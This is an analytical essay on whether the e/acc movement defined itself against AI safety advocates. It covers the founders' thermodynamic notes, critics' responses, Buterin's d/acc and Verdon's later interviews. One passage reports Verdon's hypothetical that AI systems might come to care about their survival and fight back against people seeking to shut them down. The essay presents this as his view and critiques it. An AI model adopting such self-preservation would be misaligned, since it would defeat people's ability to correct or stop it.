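The philosophy e/acc's founders wrote down would make as much sense if there were no AI safety advocates. But they gave it a name that mocks effective altruists and promoted it by ridiculing people who fear AI. Many supporters seem to have ignored the philosophy and adopted the label because it praised builders. The answer therefore depends partly on whether e/acc means the founders' version or the supporters', a distinction that fits poorly with the movement's description of itself, according to Studio Dirt, as leaderless.

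### The physics in the founding notes

The best evidence that e/acc had ideas of its own is the notes Beff Jezos and bayeslord published in July 2022, more than eight months before the pause letter. The notes start with the origin of life, and AGI first appears about two-thirds of the way through.

Their argument starts with dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. He proposed that when an outside source such as sunlight keeps driving energy through a group of molecules, they tend to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and releasing it as heat. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Living things do this well, and do it faster as they multiply, so the founders treat evolution as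 a special case of the same tendency.

The word "exponentially" comes from what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that runs several different results together. The relevant one is Gavin Crooks's fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, for something whose surroundings stay at a steady temperature, it reads:

probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reversal = e^(Q/kT)

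Q is the heat the process gives off, T is the temperature, k is a constant of nature and e is about 2.718. The process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal if Q is 10 times kT, and about 485 million times as likely if Q is 20 times kT. This is why nobody sees smoke and ash turn back into a log.

But "exponentially favors" claims more than the theorem can support, because the formula compares a process with its own reversal and doesn't rank different futures. A dry log in a shed would give off a lot of heat if it burned, and the burning would be almost impossible to reverse, but the log may lie there for decades because nothing lights it. To predict which of two futures will happen, a physicist also needs to know how easily the system can reach each of them. England's proposal tries to deal with this for systems that an outside source keeps driving, but Truthdig calls his theory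 highly speculative and criticizes Verdon for writing as though it were established.

### From molecules to markets

The notes describe intelligence as a faster version of the same adaptation, because a creature that spots patterns can find more resources. Consciousness supposedly appears once intelligence passes some threshold. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete, and capitalism moves resources towards the ones that are useful to civilisation. Jezos and bayeslord therefore call capitalism a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Nick Land.

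England never applied his theory to economics, as Truthdig points out. The founders connect the two through the word "utility", and in one place they write "utility/energy" as if the terms were interchangeable. Utility and energy use are different things, because a business can make a lot of money and burn a lot of energy by selling people something that makes them worse off. Verdon gave examples himself in a 2026 interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, who hosts the podcast Manifold, when he complained that a philosophy of maximising pleasure leads to slot machines and TikTok "brain rot", both of which free markets produce.

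The founders' case for free markets rests on Ronald Fisher's theorem about natural selection, which Jezos later used in his conversation with Andreessen. In its simplest form, it reads:

yearly change in the average growth rate = variance of the growth rates

Variance measures how much the members of a group differ. Suppose half of a population grows at 1 per cent a year and half at 3 per cent. The average is 2 per cent, the variance is 0.0001, and the average starts to rise by 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster half takes over. If the two halves grow at 0 and 4 per cent instead, the average is still 2 per cent, but the variance is four times as large and the average rises four times as fast.

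Fisher's theorem is about inherited differences in a constant environment. Companies copy their rivals and change strategy as they go, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy. "Fitness" here means only how fast something multiplies. To call that progress, the founders have to assume that people want whatever multiplies.

Variation over time has a different effect. A population that triples in nine years out of ten and dies out in the tenth has high average annual growth but still goes extinct. Fisher was describing differences among members of a population living at the same time, but the fear of extinction from AI concerns the chances a single civilisation faces over time. Hsu put a version of this to Verdon, suggesting that doomers would accept plenty of variance as long as the chance of disaster for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that disruptive innovation comes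 from the extremes, and that "you can't make that trade". But investors routinely make that trade, since limited liability lets them back a hundred wild ideas while capping what they can lose on each.

Jezos and bayeslord also argue against central planning, which is probably the strongest part of the notes because the argument doesn't depend on physics. They say that planners work from simple models of a chaotic society, that information gets distorted on its way up a hierarchy, and that one corrupt person at the top can ruin everything below. Friedrich Hayek and other economists were making related arguments in the 1940s. In a footnote, the founders suggest that governments should compete too, as an archipelago of "network states" trying to attract members and capital. But if nobody can predict a society well enough to steer it, nobody can predict that faster AI will turn out well, and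 Jezos and bayeslord write instead of "having faith" in the process.

### What the universe wants

The founders say e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by building ever larger and smarter civilisations that capture more free energy. In Truthdig, Émile Torres calls this a fallacy any undergraduate philosopher would recognise, since how things are doesn't by itself show how they ought to be.

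A commenter below the notes made the same objection with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. A reader of *The slow death of the accelerationist* argued that if everything is part of nature, then so are altruists and regulators, and e/acc's supporters need to explain why thermodynamics produced them. By the founders' reasoning, a regulator who succeeds in stopping AI is also carrying out the will of the universe.

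The argument needs another premise, for instance that life and intelligence are precious and that more of them would be better. Jezos and bayeslord seem to believe this, since they call life a "very special state of matter" and want it to spread beyond the solar system so that it can last. Many effective altruists would agree. But the premise leaves open whether building AI as fast as possible makes life more or less likely to survive, and one can't work that out from thermodynamics.

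By 2026 Verdon had a more explicit premise. He told Hsu that persistence is what is good, and that a civilisation persists by capturing free energy. He regards pain as a noisy signal of a threat to survival, so he would rather aim directly at survival than at pleasure. He said that when rationalists ask why he wants to maximise suffering, he asks them what suffering is, because it isn't an objective thing in physics. Later in the same answer he warned that a regime run by doomers would "cause a lot of suffering", which is a good reason to oppose a regime but doesn't come from physics.

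### Counting the opponents

If each line counts as one point and the short closing summary is left out, the July 2022 notes contain 36 points.

| Subject | Points | Opponents named |
|---|---|---|
| Life, evolution and intelligence | 6 | None |
| Organisations and capitalism | 4 | None |
| Acceleration, markets and variance | 3 | None |
| Why central control fails | 6 | None, though one cites Chinese-style surveillance |
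| Freedom to experiment | 4 | "anti-AGI factions of EA", once |
| The will of the universe and non-biological life | 6 | Transhumanism, once |
| Closing counter-points | 7 | "AGI alarmists" and "proponents of deceleration", in the heading; transhumanism, once |

Only one point mentions people who worry about AI. Adding the seven counter-points makes eight, or 22 per cent. If the six points about central control and a passing complaint about "fear-mongering" are also aimed at AI safety advocates, the total is 15, still fewer than half. This measure is crude because the founders said they had put the notes together quickly, and some points only finish the thought before them.

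The seven counter-points also contain little about AI safety. In several, the founders defend the idea that minds might come to exist without biological bodies, and in one they compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the sun goes round the earth. They dismiss worries about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but feel nothing, in another, claiming without giving evidence that conscious ones will outcompete them. The last is an attack on people who would keep civilisation in a "static equilibrium", which isn't what most AI safety advocates want. None of the seven addresses the usual worry that a very capable AI might pursue goals that get everyone killed.

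The notes do not try to refute AI safety, as a document written mainly for that purpose presumably would. Readers could also argue with the notes without knowing about the feud. *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?* quotes a Reddit user who had gathered that e/acc wants to preserve diversity and competition by speeding up AI research and releasing the results openly. The user doubted that this would turn out better than being "more cautious and authoritarian", an objection about competition that does not depend on knowing about effective altruism.

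### An opponent to push against

Other evidence suggests that e/acc did define itself against AI safety advocacy, starting with its name. Verdon told Hsu that the name was "in response to EA", though he insisted that the framework behind it came from physics. The founders had also told Andreessen that they bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety. Sympathizers have described e/acc both as a reaction and as a set of ideas in its own right. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale calls it a "cultural counterforce" to doomers but also a "cohesive framework", and he and Verdon go on to discuss its compatibility with religion.

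Verdon said in 2026 that Twitter's algorithm pushed opinion on any question to two extremes. By his account, effective altruists and doomers dominated AI in the Bay Area and already held one extreme. He therefore decided to "take the antipodal point", the position exactly opposite theirs, regardless of where his own views fell between safety and unrestrained acceleration. He called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character" whom he kept separate from his real demeanour. He wanted to pull the middle of the debate towards him so that governments wouldn't over-regulate AI.

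If this is accurate, AI safety advocates helped determine what Jezos said as well as whom he insulted. Without them, Verdon might have written the same notes on thermodynamics, but he would have had no reason to take the most extreme position available.

He may have simplified the history in hindsight, though. He told Hsu that he saw the need for an "ideological counterbalance" when he arrived in the Bay Area a little over three years earlier, where every AI lab was a "doomer lab". That would have been in about the first half of 2023, well after he and his friends had named e/acc and published its principles. He could have disliked the labs in 2022, before he arrived, but "counterbalance" seems to describe what e/acc became better than why it started.

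### What the founders believe about alignment

Bayeslord, one of e/acc's founders, repeatedly denied, both to Grimes and in his posts, that the founders opposed alignment research. He objected only to people who used safety as a reason for central control. By that standard, e/acc opposes the politics of AI safety but is friendly, or at least indifferent, to the engineering.

The July 2022 notes are less reassuring because they give people little reason to do the engineering. If evolution and markets will favour conscious, beneficial minds anyway, alignment will happen without deliberate work.

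Verdon gave Hsu a fuller version of this view. He said current models have little interest in their own survival, because someone starts them up, they do some work from their notes, and they shut down. If they start to care about surviving, he said, a "subculture of humans" who want to bomb data centres might give them a reason to fight back. He would rather align interests "in both directions", so that people also care whether machines persist. He thinks capitalism already does something like this for companies and nations, by making it profitable for selfish parties to serve one another.

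Trade often makes selfish parties behave well, but mostly when each side can refuse a bad deal or punish cheating. Verdon seems to know this. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is "a huge gap in capabilities", because an entity that understands another well enough can control it. He was talking about rival companies and countries, and his remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible. But the same reasoning applies to a gap between AI systems and people. Giving everyone a personal AI, as he proposes, helps only if each AI keeps acting in its owner's interest, which is what alignment researchers are trying to ensure.

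### Mood, veneer or family quarrel?

Outside observers have disagreed about whether e/acc has a philosophy at all. Jason Crawford, who writes in praise of technological progress, said in *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future* that there wasn't much more to e/acc than "memes and vibes". He wrote the essay for the blog The Roots of Progress just after the fight over OpenAI's board. He loved the vibe, which he thought was one for builders and inventors, and he understood the backlash against effective altruism, whose constant talk of extinction he found exhausting. But he argued that builders need good answers about risk and governance. He wrote that "safety is a part of progress, not something opposed to it", because a future worth building is one in which people don't die in catastrophes.

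Crawford was wrong if he meant that nobody had written down a philosophy, but he probably described accurately what reached his social media feed.

Molly White of Citation Needed read the notes and thought their scientific vocabulary was meant to woo technologists who trust anything that sounds scientific. She sees both e/acc and effective altruism as thin cover for the technology industry's usual greed, and asks where the billionaires are who took up some "effective -ism" and discovered that their own fortunes were indefensible. It is a good question, and some effective altruists can answer it better than e/acc supporters can. White concedes that some of them give away a substantial part of their earnings, while e/acc has never asked its supporters to give up anything comparable. Still, either movement's beliefs could be true even if they are convenient for its supporters.

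Torres, in Truthdig, thinks e/acc and the longtermist branch of effective altruism are nearly the same. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put them an inch apart, with AI ethics, the study of the harm AI does to people now, about three feet away. Both groups want to fill the galaxy with intelligent life and climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. Both regard stagnation as a serious danger. One of the few contrasts e/acc's founders drew in 2022 was with transhumanism, the project of transforming human beings through technology. They said e/acc has no special loyalty to biology, but Torres points out that most transhumanists don't either. Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, has written that keeping humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy".

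Statements from both camps support Torres's view. Verdon said in 2023 that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things". When someone on X asked what to call a kind of e/acc that made exceptions for nuclear weapons, bioweapons, military AI and mass surveillance, Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's research institute answered "doomer". A participant in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* calls e/acc a "forked" group that kept many of effective altruism's assumptions.

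The small difference Torres describes between the two movements can still matter a great deal. Verdon puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero", and if he is wrong, nobody will survive to see the future in the galaxy that both movements want. Torres doesn't say so, but if the movements agree about nearly everything else, e/acc differs mostly in its rejection of AI safety. This may be the best argument that e/acc did define itself by opposition.

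Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had defended the pause letter, came to a similar conclusion. By December 2023 he thought e/acc had become effective altruism's evil twin, adopting the opposite of its rival's positions. He was fed up with people demanding that he declare himself either an accelerationist or a doomer, since he favoured nuclear power and most other new technology. He was also a target of the abuse, so he probably saw the movement at its most hostile.

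White rejects the division into two camps. She writes in Citation Needed that most people who care about developing AI responsibly are not effective altruists, and names Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender among researchers who have worked on it for years. In the first weeks after the pause letter, Gebru and Bender attacked it but had no sympathy for e/acc, which supports her point. Torres has continued to oppose both sides, and in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) describes founding an institute to campaign against the entire family of ideologies, including e/acc's relatives.

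### Buterin's version without the enemy

On 27 November 2023, Vitalik Buterin published *My techno-optimism*, his reply to Andreessen's manifesto. It is a test of whether someone could be as enthusiastic about technology as e/acc's supporters without treating AI safety advocates as the enemy.

Buterin is enthusiastic about technology. He uses a century of life expectancy figures to argue that even the world wars look small beside the gains from medicine, sanitation and food, and says that delaying technology by a decade does enormous harm. But he also says that existential risk "is a big deal" and that AI differs enough from other technologies to deserve unique care. He illustrates his position with three drawings. The anti-technology view has safety behind us and dystopia ahead, the accelerationist view has danger behind us and utopia ahead, and his own has danger behind us and several paths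 ahead, only some of them good.

Vitalik Buterin's alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralization" or "differential". He wants people to speed up protective technologies, including those that guard against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. He doesn't think companies will choose the right ones just by maximising profit.

The people he thanks for comments include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute behind the pause letter; Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's research institute; and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm. Jezos would have struggled to get comments from the same people, though commenting on a draft isn't the same as agreeing with it.

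Buterin also reports polls that bear on Jezos's theory that slowing down and seeking control are the same goal. He asked people on three platforms to imagine a technology too dangerous to release to everyone, then asked whether they would rather let one party monopolise it or delay it for ten years. Whichever monopolist he proposed, they overwhelmingly chose the delay. The polls were answered by people who happened to see them, so the results don't represent the public. But these voters evidently wanted a delay to avoid control, which Jezos's theory doesn't allow for.

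E/acc has a position of its own even without AI safety advocates as an enemy, because Buterin and Verdon still disagree when nobody is calling anyone a doomer. In 2026 they debated on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. The first topic in its summary is whether anyone can steer acceleration. Buterin thinks people must choose a direction, while Verdon, at least in the 2022 notes, trusts competition to find one. AI safety advocacy isn't what divides them, since they agree about open-source software and the danger of concentrated power.

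### What Verdon says e/acc is for now

Since Forbes named him, Verdon has spoken more about what he wants. Reason's December interview *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) takes its subtitle from his idea of a "Second Amendment for AI". By 2026 he was telling Hsu's colleague John Greer that Americans need new protections for what AI systems write, as an extension of free speech, and for people's right to own AI computing power. He compared the second to the right to own guns and said it would prevent any government from keeping all the computing power for itself. He hopes everyone will eventually own a personal AI that learns from them and that only they control.

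He has softened a little on government, saying he used to want no centralisation at all but now thinks some balance is important. Because so little information reaches the top of a society, he would let those at the top make only a few broad decisions, as a central bank does when it sets interest rates. He could imagine "some regulation for AI" one day, though he doesn't like any of the current proposals and thinks no regulation is best for now. When Greer asked whether he would want China to join an American pause, he said both countries would secretly carry on.

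Verdon advised a frightened young engineer to do whatever would most help civilisation climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. He suggested working for a rocket company, in biotechnology, or at an AI lab that was "less doomer-y". By Ord's figures, which Truthdig quotes, humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the planet could provide. Verdon multiplies the energy a civilisation uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and calls the result "the ultimate good". His company, Extropic, is trying to sell chips that deliver more intelligence per watt. He may well have founded it because of his philosophy, as he says, but the philosophy is also a very good sales pitch for the chips.

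How much Verdon talks about doomers depends on whom he is talking to. In his Manifold conversation with Hsu and the others, the three chapters with "doom" or "doomers" in their titles last about 32 minutes in total, against 23 for the one on physics. Hsu was recording in Berkeley for a documentary that he admitted had become "doomer-ish", so he asked about doom. In the debate with Buterin, which a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) rebroadcast on 9 April 2026, the chapters on thermodynamics and entropy take up about 21 minutes and the one on whether to slow AI down takes eight. Chapter titles are only a rough guide, but Verdon can evidently talk at length about other subjects when his host lets him.

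Even so, his best-known lines tend to depend on contrast with a rival. The slogan that opens the Reason interview, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us," is about as close to pure physics as e/acc gets, but it comes between a jeer at people who claim to be building a god in the human image and the words "We are not the same."

In 2026 his main target was Anthropic, which he accused of being obsessed with building a "singleton", a single AI that dominates all others. He was kinder about individuals, calling Dario Amodei a good person and telling effective altruists, "I know you mean well". He told Hsu he hoped for a synthesis with the doomers, and later told Greer that e/acc had won, "at least for now", by bringing balance to the debate. He measured the victory by how far opinion and policy had moved away from the doomers' views, and didn't mention how many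 people had accepted his physics.

### Who cared about the physics?

Most e/acc supporters probably did not share Verdon's philosophy. A commenter on *The slow death of the accelerationist* found something substantial in his mixture of machine learning, thermodynamics and economics, but thought it "too deep for most of his camp followers" and wondered whether e/acc had ever been more than a demand for an unregulated technology industry. Citing surveys, Zvi estimated that perhaps 15 per cent of people with the e/acc tag agreed with Jezos, Verdon's online pseudonym, about replacing humanity. Those surveys reached only people who chose to answer, but even if the true figure were twice as high, most people using the label would still reject the position Zvi attributed to him.

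E/acc's famous endorsers adopted the parts that suited them. Andreessen's manifesto used the language of energy but kept people in charge, and AI safety was only one of its many enemies. Verdon told Hsu that the circle around his friend Garry Tan was made up of founders and investors who like variance because one huge success pays for many failures. That is how venture capital works, and an investor can believe it without knowing about dissipative adaptation or Eliezer Yudkowsky.

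Ordinary users were often attracted by pride in building things, which the engineer Daniel Bashir also observed in the most committed. According to The New Atlantis, people in the industry had supported AI safety research before the backlash against technology, much as a financier supports the arts, so few of them could have held a grudge against it. *The slow death of the accelerationist* suggests that the movement's central tenet was rebellion against the government, the status quo and anyone who had doubted its members. AI safety advocates fitted that description in 2023, as did many other people.
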